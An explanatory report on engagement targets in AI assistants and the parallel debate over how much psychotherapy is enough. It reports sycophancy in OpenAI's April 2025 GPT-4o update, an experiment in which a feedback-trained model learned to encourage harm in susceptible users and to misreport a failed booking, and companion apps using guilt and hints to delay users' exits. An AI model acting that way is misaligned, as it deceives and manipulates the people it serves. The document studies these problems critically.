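# How Much Engagement an AI Assistant Should Seek from Its Users: Setting Objectives and Metrics

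## What an engagement target is and where it enters an AI product

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, whose rival Anthropic makes Claude. People use these programs for help with homework, code, recipes, symptoms and family quarrels. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from DoNews that relays a Bloomberg report.

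Engagement is how often, how long and how intensively a person uses a product. The term does not imply that the use is good or bad, so an hour with an assistant is the same amount of engagement whether the person finished a tax return or put off going to bed. An engagement target is any statement, reward or metric by which a developer sets how much use it wants. Some targets are explicit, such as the number of users in a growth plan. Others are implicit. A developer that always releases whichever version people use more has a target even if it never writes one down.

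### How developers measure use

Session length is the time a person spends in one sitting. Messages per day measures how intensively a person uses the product. Daily and weekly active users count everyone who did anything in the period, so a person who sends one message counts the same as one who sends five hundred. The return rate is the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month.

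The details of these definitions matter. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines a weekly active user as someone who sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. The company also tracks "depth", the number of messages a user sent in the past 28 days relative to the first 28 days after opening the account, and "breadth", the number of capabilities the user has tried so far, out of 53 categories. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. OpenAI presents this as a sign of benefit, and it may well be one. But depth would also rise if people found the product hard to stop using or had to ask twice to get a good answer, and breadth can never fall because it is a running total.

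Two engagement measures can also move in opposite directions for the same person. Ana, an invented user, keeps the books for a small firm. She opens her assistant every working day, asks three quick questions and closes it after four minutes. After the developer releases a new version, she opens it only twice a week, but for longer each time.

| Ana's use | Four weeks before the update | Four weeks after |
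|---|---|---|
| Days active | 20 | 8 |
| Weeks active | 4 | 4 |
| Messages | 60 | 120 |
| Average session | 4 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Total time | 80 minutes | 200 minutes |

The update cut Ana's visits by more than half, as measured by daily active users, and doubled the number of messages she sent, but the weekly count did not change. None of these figures show whether she is better off. The log would look the same whether the new version can draft a whole quarterly report, so she now brings it bigger jobs, or makes more mistakes, which she spends 25 minutes correcting.

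Developers could also reach different conclusions about engagement depending on whether they rely on users' own reports or on usage records. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 American ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group reported spending significantly less time with AI than the one-day group. However, usage records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or minutes. Fewer people shared records than answered the survey, which may explain part of the gap.

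### Four places where a target enters

A preference for more or less use can enter an AI product through the written specification of the model's behaviour, the reward signal in training, A/B tests before release, or the company's business goals.

A specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its model should act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and Anthropic calls its own a constitution, and both companies say they do not seek engagement for its own sake. Such a statement affects the model only when someone trains or tests the model against it. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), when OpenAI designs the rewards for training, it considers agreement with the Model Spec along with whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

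To train a model on human feedback, developers generally start with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They fine-tune it on examples of good responses so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. People can't rate millions of responses by hand, so developers commonly show them pairs of responses, ask which is better, and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores responses in place of people. In the standard version, it gives each response a number *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A)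 − r(B)))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A raises it to about 73%.

Several reward signals usually operate together, and their relative weights shape the behaviour that comes out, as OpenAI explains. A developer could add engagement to the mix openly, with a reward whenever the user sends another message or returns the next day. It can also slip in sideways. A thumbs-up records what pleased somebody at that moment, and pleasing answers may be the ones that bring people back, whether or not they help. (OpenAI added a thumbs-based signal to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic: it told users what pleased them instead of what was true or useful.)

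Hidenori Tanaka, who leads a research group at NTT Research, argues in *Mental health AI use may be popular but is it safe* that methods of this kind judge a response in the moment, while "a helpful or safe sentence doesn't necessarily point to a safe relationship". The article is opinion and offers no data, but the point holds for any reward that scores one response at a time, because such a reward doesn't measure how the user is doing three months later.

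An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the versions. Suppose 40% of people with the old model return within a week, and 41% of people with the new one. With 100,000 users in each group, the one-point difference is more than four times its standard error, so the developer can be confident that the new model caused it. Large companies can therefore detect very small changes in use and accumulate them over many releases. Whether the test contains an engagement target depends on what the team does with the result. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users after they pass safety checks, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and "usage patterns". It did not specify which patterns,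 or whether a rise in use counts in a model's favour.

The highest-level targets are business goals. In October 2025, OpenAI's executives declared a "code orange" over competition and set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year, according to a New York Times report cited by Gizmodo. Fortune (2025) described the pressure behind such goals: in December, the company had 800 million weekly users, expected nearly $10 billion from ChatGPT that year, and was counting on raising another $100 billion while Google's Gemini gained ground.

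How a company earns money affects which measure it cares about. Each message from a flat-fee subscriber adds to the developer's costs, so the developer needs her to renew but gains little from longer use. With advertising, more time in the product means more chances to show an ad. ChatGPT now carries ads, but only on its Free and Go plans (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). About three-quarters of requests on the Free plan and 57.6% on Go are unrelated to work. The commercial reason to lengthen use is therefore strongest on the accounts that people use mostly for their private lives.

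These four can conflict. A company can reject engagement as a goal in its specification and still choose between models by return rate, because the people who write the specification and the people who read the test results may have different goals.

### What people use assistants for

The right amount of use depends on what people use the assistant for. The main source on this is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI economists and outside academics. An automated pipeline sorted a representative sample of consumer conversations, so that no researcher had to read them. Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas), seeking information, and writing made up nearly 80% of the total. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, users asked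 for information or advice in 49% of messages and asked the model to do something in 40%, while the remaining 11% mostly involved reflection or play.

Personal matters made up a small share of use. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* cites figures from the study. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%, compared with 4.2% for programming.

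OpenAI has since published newer data covering July 2024 to September 2026, based on a million messages a month from adults. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from these files that practical guidance was the largest category in September 2026, at 28.1% of requests. Writing had fallen to 21.4% and technical help, which includes programming, to 4.6%, while images and other media had grown from 2.0% to 8.8%. Work-related requests had fallen from 51.6% to 32.2%. OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample, so the new series is not exactly continuous with the 2025 study. The data also exclude company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so they probably underrepresent business and technical use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026).

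Claude's usage is similar. Anthropic analyzed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in roughly 38,000 of them, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. According to the University of Michigan's breakdown, only 12% of those conversations concerned relationships, while health and careers each made up about a quarter. Relationship advice was therefore around 0.7% of all the conversations.

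For the volume of use, the classified samples are a much better guide than a survey by Zao-Sanders that seems to contradict them. The survey, cited in *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, put therapy and companionship first among all uses in 2025. It relied mainly on what people disclosed on Reddit, and people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a spreadsheet.

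They may still understate personal use, because a classifier that gives each message one topic can miss the message's other content. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on the full chat histories of 1,252 paid online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth. It also rose within individuals, by an average of 13.7 percentage points between a user's first three active months and last three. One of the researchers then read 400 of these conversations and found that nearly all also contained a practical request, such as when someone lists symptoms and then asks what a new prescription does. The sample is young and does not represent any of the four countries, but other users probably mix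 personal expression and practical requests too.

A small share of messages can still involve many people. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is close to 50 million messages. In Zhao and colleagues' sample, relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of conversations, yet only a fifth of participants said they had never used AI for social purposes.

### Why neither more nor less is the right target

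A student with an exam in three weeks may need an hour of tutoring a day until then and none afterwards. A programmer may exchange hundreds of messages with an assistant in a working day without harm, though a better model might halve that number by getting the code right sooner. A lonely person may get through a bad month with a conversation every night. If the conversations are still nightly a year later and the person has stopped calling friends, the habit looks more worrying.

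Maximising engagement is the wrong target in all of these cases. It would favour a tutor who never quite lets the student finish, a coding tool that needs many rounds, and a companion that is easier to talk to than anyone else. Minimising engagement is more defensible, since a good answer often ends the session, but a useless assistant would meet that target perfectly, and a tutor following it would turn the student away before the exam. A fixed quota doesn't work either, because an hour a day means something different in each case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged a similar problem with personality, saying that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

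A developer also can't simply sort accounts into students, programmers and lonely people, because the same person may want help with code at one time and company at another. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, an app used mainly for companionship, and found that both groups moved easily between practical help and company.

Two other fields study how much contact helps a person. Psychotherapy researchers compare the number of sessions with how much patients improve. Researchers in digital mental health, which delivers exercises and support through apps and websites, compare time in the program with changes in symptoms. Both relate use to an outcome, which a message count alone doesn't do.

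The comparison with therapy is limited because a clinician and patient typically start with a problem the clinician can diagnose, agree on a plan, and at some point agree to stop. An assistant has none of this structure. Its developer usually does not know what a person came for, and has no measure of how they were doing at the start or date by which they should be finished. The developer therefore cannot simply turn findings about the right number of therapy sessions into a quota of messages. It would first have to find out, probably by asking, what each person wanted from the assistant and whether they got it.

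## Finding where training and product tests reward dependence

Asking people what they wanted and whether they got it is slow, and many don't answer. Developers therefore rely on signals that arrive within seconds or days, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two responses, or a return visit the next morning. These signals often track benefit reasonably well, since people tend to like and return to what helps them. Problems arise when developers use the signals to change the model. If a correct answer and a compliment both earn a thumbs-up, training reinforces both, and making a model more complimentary is usually easier than making it more correct.

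A/B tests can have the same effect through selection, when a team compares several candidate models and releases the one with the best numbers. This can favor flattery without anyone intending it, as long as the candidates differ in how much they flatter and flattery raises the metric the team uses. A single test has less effect than training because it only picks one model from a handful, but the effects can accumulate because the next candidates usually build on the last winner. Tests can also favor models that prolong conversations, since a response that ends with a question often gets a reply, which adds to the message count.

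A person is dependent on an assistant if they find it hard to use it less, are distressed to lose it, or keep using it despite harm. A dependent person comes back every day, as a satisfied person might, so a product team can't use the return rate to distinguish dependence from satisfaction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

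The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes, including the thumbs-based reward, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the total reward is (1 − w) × q + w × t, where q is the score from the primary signal, t is the expected thumbs rating and w is the weight on thumbs. A candid response has q = 0.8 and t = 0.5, and a flattering one has q = 0.6 and t = 0.9. The candid response scores higher when w is 0.2 (0.74 to 0.66) and when w is 0.3 (0.71 to 0.69), but at 0.4 the flattering response scores higher (0.72 to 0.68). If the team tested two changes separately, each raising the weight by 0.1 from 0.2, both would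 pass, but releasing them together would reverse the model's behavior.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the test results and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has since committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good.

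*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful. The standout was a version staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

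The claim about daily return matters most here, because without it the episode is about badly weighted ratings. That claim rests on the four unnamed employees, but it is consistent with what Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record. He recalled that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, which was "controversial at the time". Neither account gives the size of HH's advantage or how much daily return counted in the decision compared with users' preferences.

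The emphasis on user preference seems to have gone beyond one update. The blogger ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. In the report, people involved in training described a method called "local user preference optimization", which used head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. People may have preferred them for good reasons that those tests miss, such as clearer explanations, but the preference was not evidence of a more capable model.

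The rollback restored a model that was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, even though GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. Vocal users had turned on HH within two days because its flattery was absurd. (It told one person that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business.) Their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw HH, but the milder GG remained the default for hundreds of millions of people.

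In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October Turley sent all employees a "Code Orange" message. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users, which didn't require a flattering model and which a team could have met by fixing bugs. But by tying the shortfall to the safer model, the message made that model's personality an obvious thing to change. OpenAI released a warmer version in November, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, and raised the alert to red in December. Fortune reported that OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap defended the code red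 on the record as "a way of forcing company focus".

Proposals to reduce use met more resistance. After a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), OpenAI's safety researchers considered nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, according to three employees, and that the idea was set aside for months. Those doubts may have been fair, but an A/B test on ordinary traffic can establish a gain in daily use within days, while evidence of harm takes months to collect. A company that requires the same certainty about both will therefore tend to approve changes that increase use.

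### Experiments with simulated users

Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what a model learns when user approval is the only reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model simulated the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest model, then trained it towards the well-rated responses and away from the badly rated ones.

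Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, users who wanted approval for a harmful plan rewarded the model for approving, and the model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use. In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error users could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

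The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. These users' background notes hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held without the hint of gullibility. A developer who looked at average behavior would have seen almost nothing wrong, and the model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

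The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Making safety data up to 75% of the training material did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using a second model to remove problematic conversations before training helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about the ticket and instead started talking users out of the trip.

The researchers wrote the simulated users so that harmful responses would win their approval, and they concede that one of their four settings, in which users ask for advice about a risky act, is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce harmful responses if such users exist and the developer rewards their approval, but it does not estimate how many such users there are. It also covered only one or two exchanges at a time. When the team tried as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harm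 did not significantly increase, so the results concern quick approval and not habits that build up over months.

Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found in a study with real people that training on human ratings can teach a model to persuade raters that its wrong answers are right. The GPT-4o update showed a related effect in a product, with real users' ratings. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users disclosed that they were vulnerable. Training a model to be friendlier can therefore make it flatter users more, even if the developer doesn't reward approval.

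### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which gives the app a chance to keep them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations. They then tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations per app. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye.

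Two coders looked for replies that used emotional manipulation to delay the user's exit, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average of the other five. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that design intent matters, which is plausible, but with only one exception we can't separate the effect of intent from that of other differences between the apps. The manipulative replies could come from instructions, from training on engagement, or from characters that imitate clingy people in fiction.

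To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then sent a farewell, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short goodbye exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to consider quitting such an app.

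| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

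The largest increase the paper reports is 14 times, though the average message counts imply nearly 16. These multiples are so large because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no messages afterward. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

The extra use did not come from greater enjoyment. In a replication with 1,160 people, those who saw the hint rated their enjoyment about the same as those who got a neutral goodbye (56.8 versus 57.7 out of 100 after a long chat) but were much more curious (67.7 versus 52.5). The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed only to be polite.

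For a developer, the hint is the most worrying tactic in the table. It prolonged conversations more than any other reply and did not significantly raise people's intent to quit. The pleas and the restraint would probably lead to cancellations eventually, but a team that tracked both session length and cancellations would still approve the hint. But the ratings came from people imagining an app after one exchange, and someone who got the same hint every evening might tire of it.

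### Unrequested follow-up offers

An assistant can prolong a conversation without pleading, by ending each answer with an offer the user didn't ask for, such as a checklist, a shorter version or a plan for next week. Some of these offers are useful. If Ana, the bookkeeper, asks whether a client's lunch is deductible, an offer to check the receipt against the rules may save her a step she hadn't thought of. But if the assistant told her that most bookkeepers make one mistake here and asked whether she wanted to know what it was, it would be withholding information that belonged in the answer. This works like the companion's hint that it has one more thing to say.

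Usage figures can't distinguish these two offers, because both raise the number of messages. If every answer ends with an offer and users accept each one with probability p, a single question leads to 1 / (1 − p) answers on average. At an acceptance rate of 20%, total answers rise by a quarter although nobody has brought the assistant a new problem. The acceptance rate can't distinguish the offers either, because users may accept out of curiosity. In the farewell experiment, everyone who wrote back after the hint expressed curiosity about it. A reviewer would have to read the conversation and judge whether a complete first answer would have made the offer unnecessary.

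Morgan and Ackerman's *Co-Creative Vulnerability* compares praise and continuity in chatbots to the food pellets that keep a laboratory rat pressing a lever, and argues that companies increasingly use such reinforcement to retain users. It is a position paper without data, and it doesn't establish what companies intend. But a team can produce the same effect without intending to. If it tests answers with and without closing offers of further help, and keeps whichever version gets more messages, it will end up with the offers.

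### How subscriptions and advertising change the incentive

A developer earns roughly f + (a − c) × m from one user in a month, where f is the subscription fee, m is the number of messages, a is the average advertising revenue per message and c is the average cost of answering one. Without advertising, every extra message loses money, but people who hardly use a product tend to cancel. A subscription business therefore wants regular use more than long use. It also profits from dependence when dependent users are less likely to cancel.

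With advertising, a is greater than zero. Once a exceeds c, each additional message is profitable, and even below that point ad revenue reduces the loss. ChatGPT's ads launched in February 2026 and had reached an annualized $1 billion in revenue by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a seasonal peak that may not last. In October the company extended ads to 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than 100,000 advertisers had used them by then, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

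These sums are still small per person. Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion a year is about $1.70 each, although the figure is higher for those who see ads, since many users see none. A year of ChatGPT Go, the cheap plan, costs $96 in the United States. For now, OpenAI gains far more by keeping one Go subscriber than by getting a typical free user to stay somewhat longer each session.

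OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also set limits. It promised that ads would not influence answers and stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The initial plan placed ads below an answer when there was a relevant product, but never near topics such as health, mental health or politics. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company's checks also help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. If those checks work, OpenAI earns no advertising money directly from a long nightly conversation about loneliness. But the conversation may still help form a habit of opening the app, and the same person may ask about running shoes the next morning, when an ad could appear.

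OpenAI runs ad selection separately from the system that writes replies, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains. This makes it harder for an advertiser to influence an answer, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's own tests favor models that people open more often. The promise about time is narrow too. A company could comply with its wording while optimizing for daily active users, the measure targeted for growth in the Code Orange memo three months earlier. According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), the pledge on time is harder to maintain than OpenAI's other promises on advertising.

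Courts or regulators may bring out more evidence about these decisions. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The demand doesn't establish wrongdoing, but internal test results could show how much weight the company gave return rates when choosing between models.

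### When return visits show usefulness

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The argument has force because returning takes time, which makes it stronger evidence than a survey answer. A developer that ignored return rates could also ship a worse model without noticing, since a drop after an update is often the first sign that something has broken.

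When users return, it is good evidence of quality if they could check the assistant's work before deciding to come back. A programmer knows by the afternoon whether the code ran. If it failed, she can switch to a competing assistant in a minute, so her return the next day reflects a judgment about quality. The need that brings users back should also arise outside the product. Ana, for example, has new invoices every week whether or not her assistant is pleasant.

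The inference is much weaker when someone asks whether a partner is treating them badly, or whether their business idea is brilliant. They may not learn for months whether the answer was good, and until then the agreeable answer feels better. This is one reason people can like an answer more at first than they do later. A return visit also means little when the assistant helped create the need for it, for instance by soothing a worry in a way that brings it back the next night.

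People may also return because they lack other options. Vecchione and colleagues studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom kept a diary for four weeks. The participants described benefits such as immediate and nonjudgmental listening. Many also worried about dependency or one-sided validation but kept using the chatbots, often because therapy cost too much or they did not want to burden their friends. One participant who relied on a chatbot to talk through feelings said, "I honestly don't wish [that] on anybody." The study is small and recruited only people who already used chatbots this way, so it can't show how common such ambivalence is. But a return rate can't distinguish these participants from a programmer who comes back because their code ran.

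## Learning from therapy research how much is enough

Many clinics ask clients to fill in a symptom questionnaire at the start and end of treatment, so psychotherapy researchers can compare improvement with the number of sessions. They have disagreed for forty years about what this comparison shows. They nearly always define the dose as the number of sessions, and they call its relation to improvement the dose-response curve.

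### The dose-effect model

Howard, Kopta, Krause and Orlinsky proposed the dose-effect model in 1986, using 2,431 cases from 15 studies. They treated each session as one unit of medicine and fitted a probit model, which toxicologists use to estimate what share of a population responds to a given dose. *Dose-Effect Relationship in Routine Outpatient Psychotherapy* (Stulz, Lutz and colleagues, 2013) gives the main results, which let us work out what each extra session added.

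| Sessions | Clients who had measurably improved | Percentage points added per session since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | |
| 4 | 41% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 53% | 3.0 |
| 26 | 75% | 1.2 |

The curve is log-linear, meaning that improvement grows with the logarithm of the number of sessions, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The formula 18 + 12 × log₂(n), where n is the number of sessions, reproduces all four percentages to within about a point. Going from 2 sessions to 4 adds about 12 percentage points, and so does going from 8 to 16, though that takes eight more sessions instead of two. (The simple formula would pass 100% at about 114 sessions. A probit model avoids this by working with a transformed percentage.)

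In the dose-effect model, this curve describes a typical client's response to therapy, with each session causing some improvement but less than the session before. Returns diminished, but another 22 of every 100 clients still improved between session 8 and session 26. Howard's team suggested 26 sessions as a rational limit because the benefit for the money had fallen so far by then, so the limit is partly a judgment about cost.

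Most later estimates of how many sessions half of clients need are higher. Hansen, Lambert and Forman (2002) estimated 13 to 18. Lambert, Hansen and Finch (2001), in *Patient-focused research*, estimated 21 from data on more than 10,000 patients.

Much of the spread comes from how researchers define improvement. Howard's figures include any measurable change. A stricter standard, which researchers often call recovery, requires a change too large to be measurement error and a final score in the range typical of people who don't need treatment. On the 0-to-4 questionnaire that Stulz and colleagues used, a client had to gain at least 0.39 points and finish above 2.94.

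How much therapy is enough also depends on the kind of problem. Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett (2019), in *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies*, summarize a 1994 study by Kopta and colleagues that separated three kinds of symptoms. Half of the clients recovered from acute symptoms by session 5 and from chronic ones by session 14. For symptoms rooted in long-standing personality patterns, fewer than half had recovered after 52 sessions. A client may be sleeping properly again within five weeks and still be having the same quarrels a year later, so there may be no single right amount of therapy even for one person.

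### The good-enough level model

Michael Barkham and colleagues offered a different explanation of the curve. In their good-enough level model, people improve at different speeds and leave therapy when they have improved enough. The curve flattens because the fast improvers have left, and those still attending at session 20 improve slowly or not at all. The dose-effect model instead assumes that the length of therapy determines how much people improve.

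The idea goes back to a trial in which Barkham, Rees and colleagues (1996, *Dose-effect relations in time-limited psychotherapy for depression*) randomly assigned 212 depressed clients to either 8 or 16 sessions. Improvement in particular symptoms looked linear over the sessions, but when the researchers pooled the two groups, they saw the familiar curve, with improvement slowing as sessions went on.

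The trial also had a result that neither model predicts. By session 8, more people in the 8-session group than in the 16-session group had improved on a standard depression questionnaire, though both groups had received the same number of sessions. The trial assigned clients to the groups at random, so the early departure of fast improvers can't explain the gap. Perhaps clients and therapists who know they have only eight sessions get to work sooner. The 8-session group had no such lead on interpersonal problems.

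Ten years later, *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration* (Barkham, Connell and colleagues, 2006) reported on 1,868 clients of British primary care services who had attended between 1 and 12 sessions and ended therapy as planned. Of these, 1,472 had started with scores in the clinical range and so could recover in the strict sense. Their recovery rate fell as the number of sessions rose, from 88% of those who attended one session to 62% of those who attended twelve. It should have risen if more therapy produced more recovery.

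The correlation of −0.91 between sessions and recovery rate was calculated across groups of clients. Averaging within each group removes most of the variation between individuals, so the figure doesn't show that the number of sessions nearly determined a client's outcome. In a later British study by Stiles and colleagues, clients with worse starting scores attended more sessions. The correlation between starting score and number of sessions was 0.93 when the team used the average score at each treatment length, but only 0.16 when it used individual clients. A product team that plots average satisfaction against bands of weekly use can likewise find a strong correlation even if the relation is weak among individual users.

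### When people choose their own dose

Therapy sessions can help every client even if there is no link in the records between how many sessions clients attend and how much they improve overall. In a hypothetical clinic, half the clients gain 4 points per session on a well-being scale and the other half gain 1. Everyone leaves after gaining 12 points, so the faster clients attend 3 sessions and the slower ones attend 12.

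| After session | Fast client's total gain | Slow client's total gain | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 12 (leaves) | 3 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 (leaves) | 12 |

A comparison of sessions attended with total gain will show no relation, because clients who attend three sessions and clients who attend twelve both gain 12 points. A manager might conclude that nobody needs more than three sessions and cap therapy there. The clients who improve slowly would then gain 3 points instead of 12.

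The average column also shows how Howard's curve could arise without anyone's progress slowing down. The average rises by 2.5 points per session up to the third session and by only 0.5 points per session after that, even though each client improved at a constant rate until leaving.

A small change to the example produces a falling line like the one in Barkham's 2006 study. If slow clients get tired of the weekly trip and settle for a gain of 9 points after nine sessions, longer therapy goes with smaller gains, even though each session helps as much as before.

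The reverse error is to mistake help for harm, which happens when more distressed people attend more sessions. Suppose each session lowers a client's distress by 1 point. One man starts at 10, attends 4 sessions and finishes at 6. A woman starts at 30, attends 16 sessions and finishes at 14. If we compare only their final scores, she is 8 points worse off, although therapy lowered her distress four times as much as his.

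Comparing each person with their own starting score solves this case, but a questionnaire from the first week can't correct for later events. If the woman loses her job in the fifth week and books extra sessions because of it, the job loss both raises her use and worsens her final score.

Official records show a pattern that looks much like this error. *Sick leave patterns before and after commencement of psychological therapy* (2026) compares people who started therapy with a control group, using the odds of having more than 14 days of sick leave in a six-month period. About a year after the start, these odds had more than doubled relative to the control group (a ratio of 2.14) for people who had more than 12 sessions, and had fallen by a fifth for people who had one or two. After two years, the ratios were 1.54 and 0.82.

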